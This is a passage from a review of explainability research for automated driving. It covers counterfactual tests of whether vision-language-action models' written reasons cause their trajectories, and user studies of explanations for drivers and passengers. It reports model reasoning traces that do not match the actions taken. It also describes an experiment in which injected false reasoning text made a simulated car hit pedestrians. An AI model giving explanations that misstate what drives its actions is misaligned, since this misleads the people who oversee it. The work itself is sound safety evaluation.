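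Kuznietsov and colleagues argue that automated driving can't rely fully on black-box systems, which are "not currently certifiable for safety", and that explanations are an essential part of the remedy. But a heat map or a reasoning trace concerns only one decision in one scene, and even a faithful account of why the car stopped once doesn't guarantee that it will stop the next time. Road statistics at least include rare situations in proportion to how often they occur, even those that nobody thought to list. A formal limit covers every situation that satisfies its assumptions.

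Explanations have an advantage when they reveal a general fault. The engineers who learned from GIFT that a classifier wrongly took account of obstacles on the left could predict its mistakes on streets where it had never been tested. A crash rate from Phoenix does not allow such predictions for a city with snow, and Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to new locations or other companies. They also note that single crashes can matter more than averages, since one crash each was enough to shut down the driverless programmes of Uber and Cruise.

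### Explanation as a tool for testers

Testing and explanation are easier to combine than this dispute suggests. Kuznietsov and colleagues include monitoring and validation among the five main uses of explanation methods in automated driving. A tester with a limited budget can't simulate every scene, and an explanation can suggest which ones to try. If a heat map suggests that a planner recognises cyclists mainly by their bright clothing, the tester can simulate a few hundred cyclists in dark coats. If the explanation is wrong, the simulations will show it after some computer time.

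Formal limits help sort the failures that an automated search finds. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) adds the RSS definitions of a dangerous situation and a proper response to such a search. A program can then separate crashes in which the car responded wrongly from those the car could not have prevented, such as a collision with a car that swerves into it from the next lane. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) describes how RSS assigns responsibility for a collision to whoever failed to respond properly. That is already a simple causal explanation, although it does not show why the planner failed to respond properly.

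Engineers could also use explanation methods to check whether a monitor is as independent as its designers believe. They could cover one part of an image at a time, as Kim and Canny did, and record when the planner's perception network and the monitor's each stop detecting a cyclist. If hiding the bicycle's wheels makes both networks miss the cyclist, they rely on the same clue and are likely to fail together. Such double failures are rare, so it would take a very long time to discover this from road data.

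## Do the stated reasons cause the manoeuvre?

A vision-language-action model might generate "The cyclist may move left, so slow down and keep behind" even though the images alone had already determined that it would slow down.

A counterfactual test can show whether this happened. The experimenter lets the model write its trace w, replaces it with a different text w′, and has the model continue from there to the trajectory. The camera images and past motion, o, stay the same, and so do the random numbers the model starts from. The experimenter then compares

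r( o, w ) with r( o, w′ )

If w′ reads "The road is clear, so speed up" and the car slows down exactly as before, the original sentence did not cause the decision. If the car speeds up, the text has some influence, though the images may have more.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) used this kind of test on a 175-billion-parameter language model answering multiple-choice questions, some of them from school science. A change in a multiple-choice answer is easy to see. A trajectory nearly always changes a little, so a driving experiment also needs a way to tell meaningful changes from trivial ones.

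### Measuring a change in a trajectory

The most detailed experiment of this kind on driving models appeared in October 2026. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, measure the change with average displacement error:

D = (1/H) · Σ_k ‖ p′_k − p_k ‖

Here p_k is the k-th of H waypoints in the original trajectory, and p′_k is the same waypoint after the edit. Researchers call this displacement an "error" because they normally use the formula to compare a model with a human driver, but here both trajectories come from the same model. If an edit moves three waypoints by 1, 3 and 5 metres, the average displacement is 3 metres and the final displacement, at the last waypoint, is 5 metres.

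Any change of wording can disturb the numbers inside a network, even if the meaning stays the same. Manalu and colleagues therefore also give the model a paraphrase of its own reasoning and subtract the resulting displacement:

effect = D( edit ) − D( paraphrase )

If "speed up past the cyclist" moves the path by 0.7 metres and "reduce speed because of the cyclist" moves it by 0.2, the change in meaning accounts for 0.5 metres.

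To compare models, they also blank out the camera images, measure how far the trajectory moves, and express other effects as a percentage of that distance. If blanking moves a model's trajectory by 2.5 metres, an effect of 0.5 metres is 20%.

### Five ways to edit a reason

The edits were as follows:

| Edit | What the model receives in place of its own reasoning |
|---|---|
| Delete | Nothing |
| Filler | Meaningless characters of the same length |
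| Swap | The decision sentence from a different scene |
| Mistake | A language model's rewrite with a different decision, such as "nudge right" for "nudge left" |
| Negate | A fixed template that reverses the decision, such as driving on instead of stopping |

Deletion and filler test whether the model needs any text at all. The other edits leave fluent text in place but change the decision.

Manalu and colleagues ran four models on two sets of recordings, 799 scenes from DriveLM and 349 from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV, with three random seeds. The table gives the average effect in metres after subtracting the paraphrase, and the displacement from blanking:

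| Model and recordings | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate | Blank cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
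| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION depend on having something where the reasoning goes, but much less on what it means. Replacing ORION's decision with a different one moved its path no further than rewording the original did. That fits ORION's design, in which only a compressed token reaches the planner.

Alpamayo 1.5 responds to the meaning of its reasoning trace. Each of the three changes to the stated decision moved its trajectory, by between 14.48% and 19.46% of the blanking effect. Deleting its reasons moved the path only half a centimetre further than a paraphrase did. The model apparently gets nearly everything it needs from the images and past motion, and drives much the same without a reasoning trace, but a wrong one can still send it off course.

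### Taking away the object named in the reason

A trace can also fail earlier, by giving a cause that isn't the real one. To test this, Manalu and colleagues erased the object that each model gave as its reason, such as a stopped truck, from every camera frame. They used an image-editing program that also removes shadows and reflections, and five people rated its images 4.61 out of 5 on average. The models then generated new reasons and trajectories for the edited scenes. This gave 157 cases for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

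None of the new traces mentioned the missing object as if it were still there, which is good evidence that the text depends on the images. The trajectories did not always change to match the text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck removed, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path hardly changed. Manalu and colleagues show that such mismatches happen but do not report how common they are.

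### Left, right and bends in the road

Manalu and colleagues made a simpler comparison that involved no editing. They took the scenes in which a model's own text specified a move to the left or right, and checked which side its trajectory ended on.

| Model and recordings | Path ended on the stated side | Share | Gap between median "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% | 7.06 m |
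| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89% | not given |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 49% | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 71 of 155 | 46% | 0.01 m |

Tossing a coin would match Alpamayo 1.5's stated direction in about 77 of the 155 scenes.

The shape of the road could explain part of this. Manalu and colleagues use the path's endpoint to judge whether the car went left or right, and describe no correction for bends. Alpamayo 1.5 plans 6.4 seconds ahead, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 89 metres. On a bend of radius R, a car that stays in its lane ends up about 89²/(2R) metres to one side. That is 4 metres for a radius of one kilometre, a bend that a driver would barely notice. If the road bends this gently to the left, a car that moves a metre to the right around a barrier will still end up on the left, even though it made the manoeuvre its text described. AutoVLA's 7-metre gap suggests that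 many of its scenes involved real turns, where a slight bend in the road can't change the side on which the car ends up.

Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) had the same problem in *Drive the Thoughts* when building software to detect mismatches. Judges that received only raw coordinates mistook ordinary curve-following for a sideways manoeuvre. Adding the car's position relative to its lane made all four judges they tried more accurate. They also checked Alpamayo 1.5 by hand. Of 100 traces that described the scene correctly and proposed a safe, sensible action, 74 matched their trajectories. That figure covers braking and lane-keeping as well as sideways moves, so it doesn't refute the 46%, but it suggests that comparing the model as a whole to a coin toss is too harsh.

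Left and right bends should partly cancel out over 155 scenes, so curvature explains the tiny gap between the medians less well. Measuring each path against its lane would show how much curvature matters.

AutoVLA's results show why agreement between a stated decision and the vehicle's path is poor evidence that the decision caused the path. The path nearly always ended on the side given in the stated decision, but replacing that decision with one from another scene barely changed the path. The text and the path probably both follow from the same images and driving instructions.

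### What 19% of blanking means

The 19.46% is measured against the effect of blanking the camera images, so it is not the share of Alpamayo 1.5's decision that comes from its reasons. Blanking removes the lanes, the kerbs and every other road user at once, while an edited trace changes one decision. Blank images are also unlike anything in the training data. The scale is suitable for ranking edits and for comparing models that differ in how easily their trajectories change.

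It would be better to compare the change in the path with the change expected if the car followed the new text. The "mistake" edit moved Alpamayo 1.5's endpoint by 2.09 metres on average. That is about right if most edits turned a nudge to the left into a nudge to the right, but far too little if many turned "stop" into "carry on". A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 3 m/s² stops after 32 metres, so its endpoint should be 57 metres from that of a car that keeps going. An average over both kinds of edit can't distinguish these cases. Displacement also measures only distance, so it doesn't show whether the path moved in the direction described in the new text.

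The choice of checkpoint, the saved version of a model's weights, also matters. The released Alpamayo-R1 that Manalu and colleagues tested had been trained only by imitation. NVIDIA credits reinforcement learning with raising the agreement between reasons and actions to 0.85, so these results do not test that score. Alpamayo 1.5, which was trained with reinforcement learning, responded most consistently to meaning.

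### Braking for an imaginary car

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) at Uber's automated-vehicle group tested whether stated reasons affect the manoeuvre by putting false reasons into ORION and both Alpamayo models in the CARLA simulator. They first checked the method by removing each model's own text and putting it back, which changed nothing in any of 24 experiments.

When Alpamayo 1.5 was given text saying that a car was in the way on an empty city street, the distance it planned to travel over two seconds fell by 0.39 metres. Text about a pedestrian had a similar effect, and text telling it to accelerate increased the distance by 0.08 metres. In closed-loop driving these small changes added up. After 5.9 seconds, the vehicle given the text about a car was 20.1 metres behind where it would otherwise have been.

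Nguyen and colleagues also tested the reverse by pairing a real obstacle with text that falsely described the road as clear. The car always stopped without the false text, but with it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. The model still braked every time for a stopped car that filled the lane, apparently because that obstacle was too obvious for the text to override.

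ORION behaved very differently. When the researchers inserted a trace from one of its own braking moments throughout a drive, its planned path shortened by 0.437 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened the path by 0.429 metres, and the single word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 0.846 metres. So the text affects ORION's driving, but not through its meaning. Yet ORION's actions matched its stated intentions better than Alpamayo 1.5's did. Some of Alpamayo's mismatches were harmless, because the text still prescribed braking when the car was already moving very slowly.

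The measured Alpamayo effects are probably larger than they would be on real roads. NVIDIA trained these models on real streets, so they may see less well in CARLA's artificial images and rely more on the text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore call their figures upper bounds. They expect the direction of the effects to hold on real roads, and Manalu and colleagues' results support this, since the same model also responded to the text's meaning in real recordings.

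### Planning that does without reasons

A year earlier, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, had reached a bleaker conclusion. They trained their own driving models on about 50,000 recorded scenes, each with a written explanation, and withheld different kinds of information from different models. These are scores out of 100 for planning three seconds ahead:

| What the model used | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
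|---|---|---|
| Images, motion and route data, written reasons | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Images, motion and route data | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Motion and route data only | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Images and written reasons only | 54.56 | 79.19 |

The third model drove without visual input and did as well as the others. Song and colleagues propose that planning relies mainly on the car's recent speed and path, and that the reasoning is a by-product. In another test, they mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded path, so that a past move to the left looked like a move to the right. In every case they inspected, the model still wrote a correct argument for going left but then planned a path to the right.

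Manalu and colleagues object that comparing separately trained models can't show whether one finished model depends on its own text. The objection is sound for the table, but Song and colleagues also tested a single model by replacing the decision in its reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene. The closed-loop score fell only slightly, from 92.38 to 92.17. This score is less sensitive than displacement, however, because a path can shift somewhat and still score well.

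The result also reflects the benchmark, because most cars carry on much as they were over three seconds. A model can therefore score over 92 by extending the car's recent motion, and a model that has learned this shortcut doesn't need reasons or camera images. Alpamayo 1.5's response to edited text suggests that this isn't entirely true of models trained on harder cases.

### Useful reasons and faithful ones

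Reasoning can improve driving without explaining it. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call reasoning functional if it leads to better actions, whether or not it is faithful. On 200 scenes, they compared Alpamayo checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found that trajectories often improved while the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

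Their definition of a fully faithful model is strict. The model describes the scene (z₁), gives a justification (z₂), names a manoeuvre (z₃) and outputs a trajectory (a), and each step may use only the one before:

o → z₁ → z₂ → z₃ → a

In such a model, overwriting "keep lane" with "turn right" would have to produce a right turn, because the images couldn't affect the trajectory any other way. CW-Net's concept layer is meant to be this kind of bottleneck. Alpamayo doesn't have one, because its decoder also has access to the images.

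Testing a model by overwriting each step is too slow to use as a training signal, so Foutter and colleagues check whether the steps fit together. A judge answers five yes-or-no questions:

1. Does the description match the images?
2. Does the justification follow from the description?
3. Does the manoeuvre follow from the justification?
4. Does the trajectory carry out the manoeuvre?
5. Does the trajectory also fit the justification?

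They prove that a fully faithful model passes all five tests if the judge is perfect. The converse is false, because a model can write a coherent account of slowing for a cyclist, and slow down as stated, when it was actually responding to a van's brake lights.

The proof also assumes that a faithful model reasons sensibly. A model could write "cyclist ahead, so speed up" and speed up for that reason. Its trace would cause the action, but a judge would reject the justification. Passing the checks is therefore a necessary condition for reasoning that is both faithful and sound, not for faithfulness alone.

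### Training with Pinocchio

Foutter and colleagues turned the checks into a reward. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled example traces, agreeing with the majority of human annotators on 87% to 95% of them, depending on the question. A smaller model called Pinocchio learned to imitate these labels, and then served as a critic during reinforcement learning. The table shows the results on about 20,000 German scenes, after training on American ones:

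| What reinforcement learning rewarded | Trajectory error | Passed all five checks |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Accurate trajectories | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Reasons that match the expert's | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| Accurate trajectories and Pinocchio's approval | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

The paper's summary reports these gains as 4% and 18%, which are percentage points over the third and second rows, respectively. Pinocchio's trajectory error was nearly 4% higher than with a reward for accuracy alone. Most of its advantage came from the last two questions, about whether the trajectory fits the text. The reward for expert-like reasons did better than Pinocchio at matching the description to the images.

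Gemini also judged the final results. This favours a model that learned from a critic trained on Gemini's labels, so human judges might find a gain smaller than 4 points.

The researchers then used Gemini to paint hazards such as fires, wrong-way vehicles and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. They counted how often a model both recognised the hazard in its text and acted appropriately because of it. Their model did so in 7.6% of scenes (about five) and Alpamayo 1.5 in 4.6% (about three), which is the reported 1.6-fold improvement. A difference of two scenes could easily be due to chance, and both models failed in more than 90% of scenes.

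### Questions about causes

Another way to test the reasoning is to ask the model what matters in a scene. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) classifies the things in view by their effect on the car. A green light that lets the car proceed is active. A pedestrian waiting by the crossing is dormant, because they would become relevant if they stepped forward. A parked car off to the side is a distractor. These labels were used to build 7,285 questions and 1,000 reference trajectories for altered scenes, such as one where the light is red.

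Cosmos-Reason-2, which isn't a driving model, did best of the 13 models, answering 70.6% of the questions correctly. Guessing would give 45.8%. Alpamayo 1.5, whose language backbone comes from the same family, got 36.9%. A score below guessing suggests trouble with the format as well as the reasoning, since the benchmark counts unparseable answers as wrong.

When the question described an altered scene, most models did not adjust their driving to match. ORION's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of cases. Alpamayo 1.5 changed course meaningfully in the right direction in 16.8% of cases, and the best model, WiseAD, did so in 48.7%. The cameras still showed the original scene, so a model that gave more weight to its camera images than to the text would fail this test, even though doing so is often safer.

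Across 13 models, Chembu and colleagues also found almost no correlation between how well a model answers questions and how accurately it drives in ordinary conditions (r = −0.1), and conclude that language and planning are decoupled. With so few models, the true correlation could lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. Even if it were zero, a model's text could still affect its path, because the correlation only measures whether models that answer better also drive more accurately.

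The researchers tested on one scene whether the stated reasons cause the manoeuvre. They gave Alpamayo 1.5 five contradictory reasons, including an emergency stop and a left turn, and its trajectory did not change. This conflicts with what Manalu and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues found over many scenes. The car was accelerating through a green light, so visual input may have outweighed the stated reasons. But the trajectory stayed the same even when the researchers masked the images and past motion, which is harder to explain.

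### Can better training fix it?

Developers of these models can reasonably reply that most were never trained to follow their own text. Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026), in *Commit2Drive*, blame labels that nobody checked against the recorded trajectory and rewards that mainly score the trajectory. When each scene has one correct path, a network can learn that path from the images without using the text.

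Their remedy is to train the model on several trajectories for the same scene. Each decision is to stop, slow down, keep the current speed or accelerate, with a target such as the speed to reach. A program generates a matching trajectory for each decision that would be safe and legal. When the car is behind a cyclist, for example, the images are identical for "slow down" and "stop", so the model can produce the right trajectory only by using the decision. In closed-loop tests in CARLA, the decision and the trajectory disagreed only 1.8% of the time. In MindDrive, an earlier model with a similar design, they disagreed in the vast majority of frames.

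The two Alpamayo models offer some support. Nguyen and colleagues found effects three to five times weaker in Alpamayo-R1 than in Alpamayo 1.5, and attribute the difference to reinforcement learning. Manalu and colleagues say the models differ only in this last stage of training, but Nguyen and colleagues report that Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger backbone and more training data. Either could have contributed to the difference.

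NVIDIA's researchers have also found signs that the text matters in the older model, Alpamayo-R1. In *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026), they added noise, fog and lighting changes to the images in 1,996 scenes. When the model's stated reason changed, its trajectory deviated 5.3 times as much as when the reason stayed the same. The altered images could have changed both, so this doesn't establish that one caused the other. Trajectory error was also 11.8% lower when the model wrote out its reasons than when it was cut off after one token. But the model may need the extra tokens more than the reasons in them, because in Manalu and colleagues' table, deleting the text moved its path by 0.219 metres, while replacing it with meaningless filler moved it by only 0.027.

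On balance, the reply holds for the link between the stated decision and the trajectory. Commit2Drive shows that training can make this link strong, though Zhang and colleagues say the constraint is "learned and not guaranteed". There is much less evidence for the link between the stated cause and the decision, and rewards for consistency may make the reasoning worse. Chembu and colleagues suspect that Alpamayo gives poor answers because such a reward ties its text to familiar manoeuvres, but they compared only three training methods and did not retrain any models.

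Stronger coupling is also risky, as the collisions with pedestrians in CARLA showed, because a model that follows its text will do so even when the text is wrong. In Yu and colleagues' sample of 150 traces from Alpamayo 1.5, 50 were unreliable, mostly because they misdescribed the scene. Nguyen and colleagues suggest catching such errors before they reach the trajectory decoder, or limiting how far the text can influence decisions that affect safety.

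Yu and colleagues would treat a mismatch between text and trajectory as a warning. Among the 100 reliable traces, 7 of the 26 trajectories that didn't match their text were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that did. Their lane-aware software flagged most of the unsafe mismatches but also raised many false alarms. This kind of check also can't catch an unsafe trajectory that matches its text.

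## Do explanations help drivers, passengers and engineers?

It takes experiments on people to find out whether an explanation helps them, even when the explanation is known to be faithful. A true reason may reach a driver too late to be useful, and a reason that had no influence on the trajectory may still calm a passenger.

Researchers have measured several kinds of help. Some ask participants whether they liked an explanation or how much they trust the car. Others ask participants to predict what the car will do, estimate participants' mental workload, time how quickly they take over the steering, or test whether they can find a fault. An explanation can easily improve one of these measures while worsening another.

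Suppose a car deals safely with 95 cyclists out of 100 and would hit the other five unless its driver stepped in. A reassuring message at every cyclist would raise the driver's trust and make the five collisions more likely. A display that picked out the five would lower trust in those cases and perhaps raise it in the others. Average trust might hardly change, although the driver would be much safer, so the reassuring message would score better in a study that measured only average trust.

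Correct predictions don't guarantee a timely takeover either. A driver who spends two seconds reading a display may learn what the car is about to do but have no time left to prevent it. An engineer with the same display and a recording of the drive can study them for hours.

### Three road tests with CW-Net

The most direct evidence on safety drivers comes from a Motional robotaxi fitted with CW-Net, the planner with a concept layer. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the *Nature* paper, describes three cases in which the displayed concepts were relevant to what people believed about a stop.

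In one case, the display showed a pick-up zone, where robotaxis collect passengers, as the reason for a stop. This case is the weakest of the three as evidence about causes, because the original planner was driving and CW-Net only ran alongside it. The concepts on the display therefore played no part in the stop and explained it only post hoc.

In another case, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the reason. The researchers took the cone away, but the car still stopped. According to Tomov, the display pointed to a stopped vehicle ahead, although the road was empty, and the planner had "hallucinated" it based on its training data.

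Removing the cone was a counterfactual test that needed no explanation method. It showed that the cone wasn't necessary for the stop, but it didn't suggest another cause. The display suggested one, and an engineer could confirm it by setting the value of "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero and checking that the planner then drives on. A passenger looking at the display would have seen only a false statement about an empty road.

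The cyclist case matters most for safety. The car stopped every time it approached a cyclist, so the safety driver reasonably concluded that it was stopping for the cyclist. CW-Net's concepts indicated that the planner was not taking the cyclist into account. MIT News reports that the planner's trajectory would have ended in a collision, and that the emergency braking system stopped the car when it got too close. After seeing the display, the safety driver became more cautious around the cyclist, and later analysis showed that the caution was justified.

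However, a missing concept is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the classifier misses some concepts that apply. If the display fails to show "close to cyclist" once, the cause could be a classifier error. Several displays in a row without the concept would be more convincing, but less so than if the errors were independent, since a classifier that misses a cyclist once is likely to miss the same cyclist again. This case is persuasive because of the later analysis of the braking system.

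Here the explanation helped by reducing the driver's trust. The driver had drawn a wrong conclusion from watching a series of successful stops, and more successful stops would have strengthened that conclusion.

### What one driver on a closed course leaves open

These are case studies with one safety driver, and no other driver made the same approaches without the display for comparison. The driver also gained experience with each approach and might have become suspicious even without the display. The three cases are also a selection, because the team dropped a fourth.

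According to the preprint and MIT News, the tests took place on a closed course, though Tomov writes that the team also collected data on public roads around Las Vegas. On a closed course, the driver could look at the display without also watching for traffic, pedestrians and changing lights. The tests therefore can't establish whether a safety driver in heavy traffic would notice that a concept was missing, or would notice it soon enough.

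The planner was an earlier experimental version with what Tomov calls "notable gaps". Its many faults made it a good test for an explanation method. A more mature planner would fail less often, so most of the odd labels on its display might be classifier errors, and a safety driver who had seen many of these might reasonably stop looking. The road tests therefore show that such a display can expose a serious misinterpretation by the planner, but not how often it would do so in a working fleet.

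It is unclear how much explanations help engineers. Tomov says the explanation made it easier for the researchers to understand, predict and eventually resolve the phantom stop. No other team worked on the same fault without the display, so nobody can say how much time it saved. The experiment with OCTET's altered images had a comparison group, but it used a classifier with a flaw the researchers already knew about.

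### The online studies

To extend the test beyond one driver, Kenny and colleagues presented the road cases to 120 people online. They measured how strongly participants agreed with a mistaken belief about each stop, such as that the planner was responding to the cyclist. Average agreement was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 without them.

Such a large shift makes it unlikely that the safety driver was unusual in finding the concepts understandable. It doesn't show that people could tell a good explanation from a bad one, because the researchers already knew which belief was wrong and showed explanations that counted against it. A convincing false explanation might have moved people just as far from a true belief.

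For the *Nature* version, the team ran larger online studies using real driving situations recorded in Las Vegas. MIT News reports that explanations significantly improved participants' ability to predict how the vehicle would behave. Prediction is a better measure than agreement because predictions can be checked against what the car actually did. "Significantly" means the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but MIT News doesn't give its size. The participants also weren't responsible for a moving car, so the studies don't show whether they would have braked in time.

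### Drivers who still have to drive

Experiments on drivers predate neural planners. *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) used a driving simulator in which the car could brake by itself. Just before it did, a voice told the driver what the car was doing ("The car is braking"), why ("Obstacle ahead"), or both.

Drivers who heard only what the car was doing, such as "The car is braking," drove poorly even though the message was accurate. Those who heard only the reason drove better, and drivers preferred this kind of message. Those who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings. A carmaker that chose messages based on customers' preferences would therefore not have chosen the safest version.

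Later work has looked directly at takeovers, in which an automated car hands control back to its driver. *Investigating effects of multimodal explanations* measured how quickly 82 people in a driving simulator took over in several kinds of urgent situation, and what errors they made. Explanations that used two types of display were more effective than those that used one. This result helps dashboard designers decide how to present an explanation, but it doesn't show whether the explanation is accurate. Drivers could take over just as promptly after a message that misreported the planner's reasons, as long as it got their attention and the hazard was real.

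Spoken explanations also take time. "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road" has seven words and takes about 2.8 seconds to say at 150 words a minute. A car braking from 50 km/h at 8 m/s² stops in 1.7 seconds. If the message starts when the braking does, the car stops before the message ends. The explanation can reassure the driver afterwards, but it can't help with the stop. To help in a takeover, it has to start earlier, when predictions are less certain, or be much shorter.

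### Passengers on real roads

Nobody expects a robotaxi passenger to take over driving, but explanations can make the passenger more comfortable and give them some idea of what the car can handle.

Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023), in *What and When to Explain?*, tested explanations in vehicles on the road, using mixed reality to overlay information on the passenger's view. They compared displays of what the car had perceived, what it was attending to, and both together, shown either constantly or only in risky situations. Showing what the car had perceived improved passengers' awareness of the situation and their ratings of usability, trust and safety, even when the display gave no causes. It did not add to their mental burden.

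A picture of the detected objects seems to give passengers much of what they want, which weakens the argument that they need faithful reasons. A product that shows this picture may also be cheaper to build than one that gives reasons, because the car has to detect the objects anyway.

But the same display that reassures a passenger can hide a fault that a safety driver needs to know about. In the cyclist case, according to Tomov, the vehicle was detecting the cyclist properly, but the planner ignored the detection. A screen showing a box around the cyclist would have confirmed the driver's mistaken belief.

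In a road experiment, *TimelyTale* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) recorded when passengers wanted an explanation and what they wanted explained. Participants believed that they were in an automated vehicle, but a hidden person was driving. Cameras, motion sensors, a pressure-sensing seat and a thermal camera aimed at the passenger's face collected 15.2 hours of data. Data on the car's motion and the passenger's bodily responses were key to predicting when someone would want an explanation. Passengers are presumably more likely to want one when the car swerves sharply than when another car is merely present.

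That evidence is about demand for explanations, and people may ask for ones that do them little good. It may still help a designer avoid offering an explanation every few seconds. Earlier experiments reviewed in *TimelyTale* found that explanations build more trust when given before the car acts than after.

Kim, Hwang and colleagues want passengers' trust to match what the car can do, and don't treat more trust as the goal. A passenger who can't take over can still decide whether to get in, and someone who trusts the car too much may rely on it in extreme weather or other conditions it wasn't designed for.

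### Wrong explanations of good driving

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, isolated the effect of wrong explanations by keeping the driving the same. They showed 232 people in the United States 10-to-30-second simulated videos of an automated car. Every participant saw nine scenes in three versions, with the explanation given by a voice and a dashboard display. In a scene where the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, one version gave the correct explanation. Another gave the wrong reason, that the car was braking for a cyclist, and the third gave both the wrong action and the wrong reason, that the car was merging right because of a cyclist.

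The ratings run from 0 to 10, and the column on reliance gives the share of answers in which people would rather rely on the car than take control:

| Explanation | Comfort relying on the car | Would rely on it | Satisfaction with the explanation | Confidence in its driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right action, right reason | 4.59 | 37% | 6.38 | 5.16 |
| Right action, wrong reason | 3.48 | 24% | 3.13 | 3.68 |
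| Wrong action, wrong reason | 2.71 | 16% | 2.20 | 2.84 |

Unsurprisingly, people disliked the wrong explanations. They also thought less of the car's driving (last column), even though it drove identically in all three versions. Among the videos that misdescribed the action, confidence fell further when acting on the description would have caused an accident.

Whether that loss of confidence is a mistake depends on where the error came from, which people can't tell from inside the car. If the planner took the pedestrian for a cyclist, a faithful explanation gives them a good reason for doubt, since the confusion might matter next time. If the planner correctly identified the pedestrian but a separate text generator wrote "cyclist", they lose confidence in the driving because of an error that was only in the explanation.

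The experiment probably exaggerates how much people notice wrong explanations, because each participant saw every scene three times with different explanations, which makes a wrong one stand out. The participants were also young, with an average age of 23.6. They never saw a scene without an explanation, so the study can't show whether a correct explanation is better than none.

### Vague messages and visible mistakes

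Vaguer explanations might avoid the problem. "Stopping for a road user" is correct whether the car has seen a pedestrian or a cyclist. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *A transparency paradox?* with 39 people in a virtual-reality driving simulator. Each person took three rides of about four minutes. On one ride, the messages were too vague to reveal any errors in what the car had detected. On the other two, the messages were specific and some contained visible mistakes, such as calling a car a van. One of these rides had mistakes in 1 of 22 messages, and the other in 12 of 24. None of the mistakes affected the driving.

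After each ride, participants gave ratings on a seven-point scale:

| Messages | Felt safe | Felt anxious | Felt like taking over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Specific, 12 of 24 wrong | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

The researchers expected vague messages to make people feel safer but found no evidence that they did. A single wrong message in four minutes did not measurably reduce feelings of safety or increase anxiety. When half the messages were wrong, people were clearly more anxious than on either of the other rides. They also had a stronger urge to take over than with vague messages, although the simulator gave them no way to do so.

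The study leaves a wide gap between 5% and 50%, and current systems may well fall in that gap or above it, because a third of the Alpamayo 1.5 traces in Yu and colleagues' sample were unreliable and most of CW-Net's reported concepts didn't match their labels. The comparison is rough, since a trace can be unreliable in ways a passenger wouldn't notice, but output of that quality would need a lot of filtering before passengers saw it. An engineer, though, can tolerate many false labels if some of them help locate a fault.

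### Mistakes that people can't see

In both of these experiments, participants could notice the car's errors by looking at the road. They can't do this when an explanation is plausible but unfaithful. People lose trust in a system when they see its errors, even if it deserves that trust, and they may go on trusting it too much when its errors are hidden.

Kaufman and colleagues cite an experiment by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended not to notice wrong explanations and kept believing the system. Omeiza and colleagues cite evidence that placebo explanations can have positive effects similar to those of real ones. If that holds in a car, a developer can learn almost nothing about an explanation's quality from a rise in trust after it.

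Studies of language models have had similar results. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites findings by Palta and colleagues and Fan and colleagues that people are often persuaded by a model's explanation even when its answer is wrong, which may make them worse at detecting errors. These studies didn't involve driving, and a passenger has evidence that a chatbot user lacks, such as the feel of the brakes. But a vision-language-action model's explanations are just as fluent, and the car usually drives well enough to make them believable.

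Misplaced trust in an automated vehicle may not harm a passenger during a given ride, but it is dangerous in a safety driver, whose job is to notice when the vehicle is wrong and intervene. A study that found only that explanations increased safety drivers' trust would therefore not show that the explanations helped them.

### Explaining only what needs it

One response to much of this is for cars to explain less. A car that explains only surprising or risky events interrupts people less and has fewer chances to give a wrong explanation. Kim, Yeo and colleagues found that an estimate of traffic risk could be used to decide when to show an explanation, which was particularly useful when passengers had too much information.

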